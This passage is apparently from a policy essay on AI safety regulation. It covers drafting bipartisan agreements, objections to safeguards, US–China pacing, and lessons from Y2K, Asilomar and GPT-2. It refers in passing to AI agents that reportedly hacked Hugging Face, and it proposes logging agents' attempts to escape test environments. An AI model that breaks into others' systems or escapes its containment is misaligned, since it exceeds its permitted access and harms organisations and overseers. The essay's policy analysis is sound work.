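Hawley comes closest to the attitude that an incompletely theorized agreement needs. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said he didn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but he wants companies to pay if they recklessly build an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. He also rejected any exemption from competition law that would let AI companies work together, so supporters of safeguards could have his help on liability but not on coordination.

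The new Democratic majorities may make agreement harder in one respect. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of companies that use AI to build better AI. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet accepted the changes. Democrats can pass a stronger bill in the House without him, but would then have more trouble finding the Republican votes to override a veto.

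An advocate could instead attach a measure to a bill that the president can't easily reject, such as the defence bill. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the administration's new federal task force is supposed to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027.

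### Drafting the agreement

The text of an agreement should describe an action that an outsider can check. A clause might read: "A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must report to the attorney general, within 15 days, any case in which its AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission." Someone who fears loss of control would see this as an early warning system, and a sceptic would see it as an ordinary rule about data breaches. The clause would have covered the Hugging Face attack. If the clause only required developers to deal with problems promptly, people would be left to argue about what counts as a problem after the next incident.

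The parties should keep their reasons out of the law's text. A preamble about human extinction would drive away sceptics, and one that called AI an ordinary product would drive away people who think it isn't. They can explain their reasons in speeches instead. But judges often look to a law's purpose when its wording is unclear, so a law without a stated purpose needs more exact definitions. The Cato Institute cites a draft in which Anthropic defined a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. People can argue about those thresholds, but they will usually know whether an event has passed them. Cato also wants the government to have to defend any shutdown before a judge, which might win over sceptics who fear officials more than AI.

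The text of the agreement should name who will enforce it. SB 53 names the attorney general. At the federal level, the most likely candidate for technical work is CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, but WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask whether changes in leadership and staff have reduced its capacity and independence. A bill that gave CAISI new duties without money would resemble the Accord in practice. Hawley's approach relies on prosecutors and the courts, so it needs less new expertise in government, but it mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed.

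A review date lets people agree to a law without committing themselves for good. It should come soon enough to matter, as Fiefia's complaint about three years suggests, and the law should state what happens if the parties can't agree at the review. If the whole law would lapse, a sceptic would only have to wait, and if it would all continue, an advocate of safeguards would have no reason to negotiate. The two sides could agree that the reporting duties will continue and that the expensive duties, such as audits, will lapse unless legislators renew them.

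## Objections from sceptics and from those who want more

Some people would refuse to sign even a well-drafted agreement. A sceptic may grant that a safeguard is worthwhile and still object to the state imposing it, to the companies that support it, or to the stronger rules that might follow. People who fear a catastrophe object that a measure mild enough for every sceptic to accept won't prevent one.

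### Acting on beliefs that others reject

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject, which draws on a familiar idea in liberalism. Demsas (2026), in *How to live with people who are wrong*, says liberalism's core purpose is to work out how to set up a society whose members disagree about a great deal. Her examples concern family life and religion, not AI. But someone who thinks the state shouldn't impose one citizen's religion on another may also think it shouldn't impose one citizen's forecast that machines will take over.

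One answer is that leaving AI alone also imposes a disputed belief. If reasonable people can reject the claim that AI is dangerous, others can reject the claim that it is safe, and they too will have to live with the consequences. Littlejohn, of the think tank American Compass, makes a conservative version of this argument in *Society Is Not Software*. He takes from Edmund Burke the view that the innovator bears the burden of proof, because breaking things is much easier than putting them back together. He complains that AI companies release a product, see what goes wrong and then patch it, which amounts to experimenting on the whole of society.

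*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. This doesn't settle the question, because liberals want the principle to protect people from majorities as well.

The objection's strength depends on the reasons for a law as well as its severity. A duty to report break-ins by AI agents is easy to justify, because a sceptic who runs a hospital has an ordinary reason to want it. A duty to report signs that a model is concealing its goals is harder to justify to someone who thinks models have no goals, although it restricts freedom very little. A ban on training more powerful models restricts freedom a lot, and if its only basis is fear of a takeover, the objection applies in full. Licences meant to prevent hacking are less clear-cut, since most sceptics accept that criminals can hack with AI but many doubt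 that a licence would stop them. The objection largely doesn't apply to strict no-regret measures, because they don't rely on the disputed belief.

### Whether modest rules lead to severe ones

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warned that demands for government power over AI may keep escalating. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI was abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" regulations. They list three features of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, it restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government, for example by emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The table applies them to four possible measures.

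| Measure | Restricts before harm is shown | Burdens people not responsible for the harm | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting required by statute | No, the duty follows an incident | Hardly, since the company's own system was involved | No |
| Outside tests before release, required by statute | Yes | Somewhat | No |
| A licence for each release, required by statute | Yes | Yes | No |
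| An emergency order against open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan describe comes from nonproliferation. To enforce it, a government would have to extend its controls from open-weight models to paid access to closed ones, and perhaps to published research. Incident reporting creates much less pressure to escalate, because American reports remain useful even if a Chinese company files none.

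Two of the essay's precedents involve restrictions that were eventually narrowed or removed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, but Congress passed only a narrower version. The federal government also put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Officials had clearly underestimated the benefits of encryption, which later became the foundation of online shopping and banking, but court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions. Neither case shows powers growing without limit. The essay's dynamite example does fit that pattern, because terrorists' use of dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance.

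A more recent example is the law California passed in 2025, which was much weaker than the bill its governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed the year before. That looks like the reverse of escalation. By late 2026, however, Newsom was considering a special session to pass further AI measures, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*. The post calls his recommendations "a good start" and expresses hope for a cap on the speed of automated AI research, which is so far only a vague possibility. Sceptics who feared that limits on research would follow disclosure rules had some grounds for that fear. But OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in the meantime, and it is reasonable to tighten rules as the evidence of danger grows.

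Governments can also use severe powers without any AI safety law. In Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, who had worked in the White House, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department. Anthropic's contract restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The department found the restrictions too onerous, and when Anthropic would not drop them, it cancelled the contract and designated the company's AI a supply chain risk. Mounk points out that officials usually reserve this label for companies such as Huawei. Kapoor and Narayanan rightly count the episode as a worrying sign of government control. But blocking safeguards would not have prevented it, since the department acted against a company for insisting on its own limits.

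Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes extraordinary powers where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. Advocates should answer and, where possible, write the limits into law. Refusing all rules is also risky, because Kapoor and Narayanan expect that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective action later. In a conversation reported in Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, Oren Etzioni, an AI optimist who accepts that AI needs regulation, said he was terrified of politicians regulating out of fear. People will be most afraid just after a disaster, so his worry is a reason to write rules before one.

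### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other risks

Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, thinks most people who warn about superintelligence are well-meaning experts, but wants to prioritise harms with ample evidence, such as biased automated decisions. The complaint goes back at least to March 2023, when an open letter called on AI labs to pause training their most advanced systems for six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas report that researchers on AI's social harms criticised the letter for giving disproportionate attention to speculative risks. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so interviewers are awed by insiders and ignore their critics.

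Narayanan and Kapoor examined public attention to AI in their October 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. Most Americans say they are uneasy about AI when asked, but only about half a per cent of people in Gallup polls name AI or computer technology as the most important issue. The hacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 produced only a few headlines. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, which by Narayanan and Kapoor's account drew orders of magnitude more coverage. They think the hacks failed to interest people because hacks are in the news every day and these had done no known harm to ordinary people.

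This is good evidence that extinction makes a better story than a hack, but it doesn't show that one story displaced the other, because the hacks had attracted little attention before Coxon resigned. His warning may even have helped. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, says in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* that senators from both parties began to advance forms of oversight within days, though she adds that attention is not the same as implementation. To show that extinction crowds out better-grounded risks, a critic would need to find money, staff or hearings that moved from those risks to extinction.

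In his 2025 newsletter, Clark raised another problem with dramatic warnings. If an advocate publicly warns of a particular misuse and it never happens, people may be less willing to listen next time. A warning that is too specific may also give someone the idea of trying it.

These are mostly reasons for advocates of no-regret measures to leave extinction out of their campaigns, which they can easily do. The objection also applies to what a measure covers. An office that takes reports only of catastrophic risks would neglect the harms Salvaggio has in mind, but it could also accept reports of biased or faulty systems, at some extra cost.

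### Who gains from rules and warnings

Many sceptics distrust safeguards because AI companies ask for them. Gilman, in *Thinking Responsibly about AI*, believes technology leaders welcome regulation only as far as it entrenches them as incumbents. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI's harms worse, but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. The essay in Breakthrough Journal reports the suspicion that industry leaders want to slow down because they have spent too much on a race that nobody can win.

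There is also evidence that the warnings hurt the companies. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that they could lead politicians to pause data centres and could spoil the companies' flotations, which would make them a massive failure as marketing. These are predictions, and the article also notes that the whistleblowers themselves can gain book deals and jobs. OpenAI did say that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. That delay appears to hurt the company, although companies can have several reasons for delaying a flotation.

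Political spending also fits the theory badly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, founded a political fund called Leading the Future with the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). The fund campaigns against candidates who advocate AI regulation. If regulation clearly benefited established companies, Brockman would have little reason to oppose it. Opponents of safeguards have interests as well. Jensen Huang, who has argued against a slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to most AI companies.

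A company can lose money from public alarm and still gain from a particular rule, so we can learn little about the rules from evidence about the warnings. A more useful test is who would write a rule and who could punish a company for breaking it. The objection is strongest against Amodei's proposal that the US government should exempt leading labs from competition law so that they can coordinate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules, though he has an interest too because he competes with them. Karpf's complaint about outside monitors is also sound. Bank regulators have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, but no such penalties back the evaluators whom Anthropic invites into its offices.

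The objection hardly applies to whistleblower protection, which makes it easier for employees to expose their employers. For any other safeguard, support from a company that might profit is weak evidence that the measure is worthwhile, so advocates still have to weigh the costs and benefits.

### China and the dispute over pacing

One objection is that regulation could slow American innovation and let China overtake the United States. Texas Public Radio attributes this argument mainly to the "tech right", a group that includes David Sacks, a former White House adviser. On this view, a precaution can be dangerous even if it makes American AI safer, because whoever leads in AI may gain military and economic power.

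In a September 2026 essay calling on the industry to pace the development of AI, Amodei proposed a series of agreements with China, ranked by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next would come testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and then a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. A general slowdown or pause would be hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent, and claimed that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

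Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that AI should develop more slowly than it could, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." More than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* (cited in Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). But President Trump pushed back, and his administration did not want to lose its advantage over China. Even Anthropic's public statements were mixed. Later that month its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, used the line "You can't do safety from second place".

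The employees' signatures show that a slowdown has support among people whose own work it would restrict, but not that Chinese companies would slow down too. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press (republished in The Times of Israel) that a slowdown was possible in theory but that the cooperation it required was "highly unrealistic".

The effect of precautions on America's lead over China depends heavily on the size of the slowdown. Suppose that American companies are six months ahead and that Chinese progress doesn't depend on theirs. After a year, a 5 per cent slowdown would leave the Americans about 5.4 months ahead, while a 50 per cent slowdown would eliminate their lead. Chinese companies that learn from American models would also slow down, so the real loss might be smaller. This supports Amodei's claim about a mild speed limit, but it doesn't support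 a long pause by one country.

Most of the likely no-regret measures have little effect on the AI race between countries. DNA screening and whistleblower protection barely slow AI research, and protecting model weights from theft helps the leading country, since a single theft could give away most of its lead. Rivalry is therefore a reasonable objection to measures that delay development by months, unless other countries adopt them too, but it is a poor reason to oppose the rest.

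### Preparing to slow down

Some people who want to keep the option of a slowdown would settle for preparing for one now. Shapira's podcast gives this idea the heading "Build the Speed Dial, Not the Pause Button". Preparation might include finding out how much AI research is already automated, developing ways to verify compliance with an international limit, and deciding who may order a slowdown.

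Some of these precautions may qualify as no-regret measures. A company that can quickly stop its own agents can use that ability in an ordinary software failure, and evaluators who work inside a company may find common security faults. But a system for verifying a treaty limit on AI research has almost no use unless governments agree to such a limit, so it is at best a low-regret measure, which a government would pay for to keep the option of a treaty open.

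The budget may be the smaller part of a safeguard's cost. Suppose that a standby system costs $200 million a year and would prevent $40 billion of harm a year if AI is dangerous. Its break-even probability is 0.5 per cent. If the system also creates a 1 per cent chance each year that officials will slow AI down needlessly, at a cost of $100 billion, its expected cost rises by $1 billion a year if AI is ordinary. The break-even probability then rises to about 3 per cent. Anyone who wants a sceptic to support the preparations should therefore spend as much effort on preventing their misuse as on reducing their price. For example, a law could require a judge to approve any slowdown and make it expire after a few months.

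### The charge that no-regret measures are too weak

Clark's list of no-regret measures included testing, security, monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, and investment in chip factories and electricity. He asked whether all this would be enough if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and answered "almost certainly not!"

Clark described three stronger actions that people might regret if AI took longer to develop. Companies could adopt security so strict that it made their employees' lives miserable, but this would slow progress, and the companies might abandon it later. Governments could require outside tests before release, which he called extremely costly and likely to provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047. Advocates could also publicise particular misuses, but they might raise false alarms. Clark didn't choose among the three. By the summer of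 2026, the heads of three leading labs, including his own, wanted outsiders to test the most advanced models before release. Because opinions of a measure can change this quickly, it is worth reassessing which ones people might regret.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) argues that it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI down by accident, which she also considers a minor harm. She sees little risk that a society that stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, and compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

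Grace's argument depends on the size of the catastrophe. In the worked example, strict limits were better than the shared package only if the chance of catastrophe was above 20.2 per cent. If the catastrophe were a hundred times worse and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Someone who sees even a 1 per cent chance of extinction can then agree with her without any exotic reasoning. A sceptic who thinks the chance is one in a million would have to accept something like Pascal's wager to agree.

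Grace is too quick to treat the harm from bad rules as mere delay. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A licensing system that left only two companies might concentrate power without slowing either. Grace's confidence about restarting after a pause is also open to question. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent AI progress has depended on a surge of investment, so a pause would probably end in an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. wolajacy also considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Nobody has paused AI on this scale, so Grace and wolajacy are both guessing about how hard it would be to resume.

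People who want stronger measures also fear that politicians who vote for a weak one, such as incident reporting, may feel that they have dealt with AI. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari calls for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A reporting law would do neither of these things.

This fear conflicts with the sceptics' fear of escalation, because a modest law that satisfies politicians won't lead them to pass severe ones. California's 2025 disclosure law evidently didn't end the matter, since the governor was considering further measures about a year later. But that is one state in an alarming year, and Congress could behave differently.

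Advocates who tell legislators that a proposal pays for itself should also say how much danger it leaves in place, to avoid giving false comfort. The original package in the worked example pays for itself if AI is ordinary, but it prevents only about a fifth of the loss if AI is catastrophic.

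## Checking later whether a precaution was worth it

If a government adopts safeguards and several years pass without a catastrophe, supporters will credit the safeguards and sceptics will say there was never any danger. The absence of a catastrophe is almost equally consistent with both explanations.

A short calculation shows why. Someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. If it is real, disaster follows in half of all periods, say of five years, and the precaution stops four disasters in five. A dangerous world with the precaution therefore stays quiet 90 per cent of the time, while a harmless world always stays quiet. After one quiet period, the chance that the danger is real is

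(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) = 9.1 per cent.

Without the precaution, a dangerous world would stay quiet only half the time, and the same calculation gives 5.3 per cent. If the periods are independent, we would need almost seven quiet periods with the precaution to learn as much as from one without it. If the precaution stopped every disaster, we could learn nothing from quiet periods about whether the world was dangerous.

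A period without a disaster doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake either. Regret, as decision theorists define it, depends on how the world turned out, but a fair judgment of a decision considers only what people could have known when they made it. Three past precautions left better evidence than the absence of a disaster.

### Repairs for the year-2000 computer fault

Early programmers saved storage space by recording years with two digits, which meant that many computers would read 2000 as 1900. People feared that huge numbers of them would fail at once and disrupt power, water and banking. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on repairs at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, although Thomas warns in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that they are not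 well supported by evidence. Hundreds of faults came to light after 1 January 2000, but none caused serious disruption. The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary.

Engineers could confirm that the fault was real by setting clocks forward. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried this in 1998, its reactor shut down. When a Chrysler factory tried it, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. Some errors also survived the repairs. According to Thomas, a system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth, and more than 150 women received wrong test results, including some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome who were told they needed no further tests.

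But dangerous faults were rarer than people had feared. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those 83 had a problem. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the end of 1999, tests had reduced the forecast to 0.001 per cent.

Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy started late, Eastern Europe did very little, and many small American firms simply waited to see what broke, yet none of them suffered serious failures. This is the right kind of evidence, since it comes from places that took less of the precaution. They still took some, however. Commentators claimed that Italy's government had spent only £1.6 million, but Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, reports that this was just the running cost of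 its co-ordination office. Figures that Thomas cites for 1999 put spending at $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. (Telephone lines are a crude stand-in for the number of computer systems.)

Late starters also benefited from other people's work. Suppliers had corrected many products, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or more to a few cents. Quiggin replies that Australia could have waited for these benefits too. That is a fair criticism of one country's policy, but someone had to develop the tools first. If the United States had spent at Italy's rate in 1999, it would have spent about $17 billion less. That is a rough measure of what it might have saved, and it is well below its total spending.

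Quiggin also thinks the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999. Gartner, a consultancy, expected 35 per cent of the failures to occur that year and 55 per cent in 2000, so the absence of critical failures in 1999 implied few or none to come. But many organisations had already made repairs by then, so the record for 1999 partly reflects repaired systems. His argument is stronger for the poorly prepared organisations that began their 2000 financial year in 1999 without trouble.

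Year-2000 repairs to critical systems were probably worthwhile, but checking nearly everything else probably was not, and the case for that wider checking weakened during 1999. Thomas and Quiggin both have positions to defend, since Thomas had led the consultancy Deloitte's international year-2000 services and Quiggin had written sceptical newspaper columns before the date arrived. Governments did little to settle the question. Australia's official account of a programme estimated at A$12 billion ran to 17 pages and did not try to compare costs and benefits.

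### The Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall his concern that the experiment might cause cancer in people. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. One kind could make bacteria toxic or antibiotic-resistant, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into material that could infect bacteria.

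The deferral lasted about seven months. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on safety procedures that would let the research resume. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that the conference's principle was to match the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976. Researchers then had to do some experiments in expensive high-containment laboratories, or not at all.

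Scientists had better evidence than the absence of a disaster. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists. Its researchers made recombinant molecules containing DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, and tested how well the molecules infected mouse cells. None was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. In January 1978 a workshop of virologists concluded that cloning viral DNA was no riskier than working with the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines that December and suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

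The order of events makes this a slightly weaker example of following the evidence. EMBO had its experimental results by 1980, after the NIH had relaxed the guidelines, so the NIH's decision depended more on expert judgement and other research. EMBO's scientists also wanted to do the restricted work and feared falling behind the Americans. They designed the experiment partly to reduce regulation, and the workshop's organisers did not officially invite the British advisory group, which included members of the public.

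Even so, later evidence supported relaxing the rules. The original rules probably prevented little harm, but scientists had no good way to know that in 1974, and a short deferral was a small sacrifice. The guidelines also allowed for amendment with experience, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Some costs were irreversible, though, such as that of a high-containment facility built by EMBO's sister laboratory in Heidelberg, which soon became obsolete.

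### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given subject. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a much smaller version, withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The company let a few academic partners study the full model before its release, but other outside researchers had to wait nine months.

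Withholding the full GPT-2 had become much less effective as a precaution by the time OpenAI released it. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size and estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The months after November are more informative than the nine before, because anyone could download the model from then on. No known disaster followed, so the worst fears about GPT-2 itself look exaggerated. Smaller harms are harder to rule out, since investigators often can't tell which model wrote a piece of spam. There is more evidence for the general worry that people would misuse language models. In 2024 OpenAI reported disrupting five covert influence campaigns that used its later models, though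 none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result.

OpenAI also hoped that the staged release would encourage other developers to think about misuse before publishing. That may have been its most valuable effect, but the company never said what result would count as success. The episode is weak evidence about withholding models that can do things GPT-2 could not.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

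Thomas complains that people now cite the year-2000 fault as a reason to ignore experts' warnings, for example about climate change. The episode did acquire a bad reputation. Quiggin found that more than 100 of 160 news stories mentioning it in October 2003 treated it as an unfounded scare or referred to the boom and slump in equipment spending. This coverage doesn't show that anyone ignored a later warning because of the year-2000 episode.

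Most of the useful research is about weather. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, found that a county's real false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Respondents' estimates of the rate were unrelated to the real one. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that false alarms had little effect on whether people in the Carolinas evacuated before hurricanes.

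The surveys rely on what people say they do, and the places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. False alarms probably do make people less likely to heed later warnings in some circumstances, but less automatically than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The evidence is also hard to apply to AI, because tornado warnings come often and from one official source, while AI warnings come from companies and researchers who contradict each other.

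In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Advice with many false alarms reduced their trust, but making false alarms slightly less common had little effect. Telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions. Someone who warns of a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster should therefore state that probability each time, including in interviews. A year without a disaster is consistent with that warning, though it would refute a prediction that disaster would happen within the year.

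### What to settle in advance

People can make a later check much more informative if they plan it before the precaution begins. The table shows what they might agree on for a hypothetical rule requiring outside testers to examine how ten AI companies isolate the agents they are developing.

| What to settle | Possible agreement |
|---|---|
| Each side's prediction | The sceptic expects serious escapes at no more than one company in two years, and the advocate expects them at four or more |
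| Data to collect | Staff hours, delays, and faults that the companies had missed |
| Near misses to record | Every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment, including those that fail |
| Expiry date | Three years after the rule begins, and six months after an independent evaluation appears |
| Who may lift the rule | A named agency, after hearing from an appointed critic of the rule and an appointed defender |

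The two sides must make different predictions, or the result can't favour either of them. Both should accept beforehand that two or three escapes would not settle this dispute. They should also agree on what counts as a serious escape, since people interpret the Hugging Face attack so differently.

The data should include companies not yet under the rule, for comparison. The year-2000 comparison was hard to interpret because countries chose when to start. A regulator could instead randomly choose five companies to begin a year early, as the economists in Michigan randomly chose which households to encourage. Direct tests of the danger, where possible, can provide evidence without waiting for an attack, as the laboratory trial with novices did.

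Near misses can provide much of the information that a successful precaution hides. In this section's opening example, the precaution stops a disaster in 40 per cent of periods if the danger is real. Suppose that each prevented disaster is recorded as a near miss, and that similar records would appear in 5 per cent of periods if the danger were not real. One recorded near miss would then raise the chance that the danger is real from 10 to 47 per cent. A period with neither a disaster nor a near miss would lower it from 10 to 5.5 per cent, almost as much as a period without a disaster would if there were no precaution.

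Organisations have little reason to volunteer such records. On the official international website for year-2000 problems, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. A rule should therefore make reporting compulsory and let inspectors check companies' logs.

An expiry date forces a decision but doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the evidence first. The Senate committee on the Year 2000 computer problem disbanded on 29 February 2000, as its charter required, although its members still expected minor faults throughout the year. The Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A law on AI should fund an evaluation from the start and require its publication before the vote on renewal.

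It is hard to choose who may lift a rule, because an AI agency would have a reason to keep a useless one and a company would have a reason to end a useful one. The agency's position would be similar to that of officials deciding on year-2000 repairs. Quiggin points out that an official who opposed the repairs risked blame for any failure, while nobody faced much blame for spending too much. He suggests giving someone the job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did when it considered new saints. The agency could still make the decision, but it should have to publish the critic's case and answer it. It should also be able to lift the rule early if the sceptic's prediction comes true by an agreed date.
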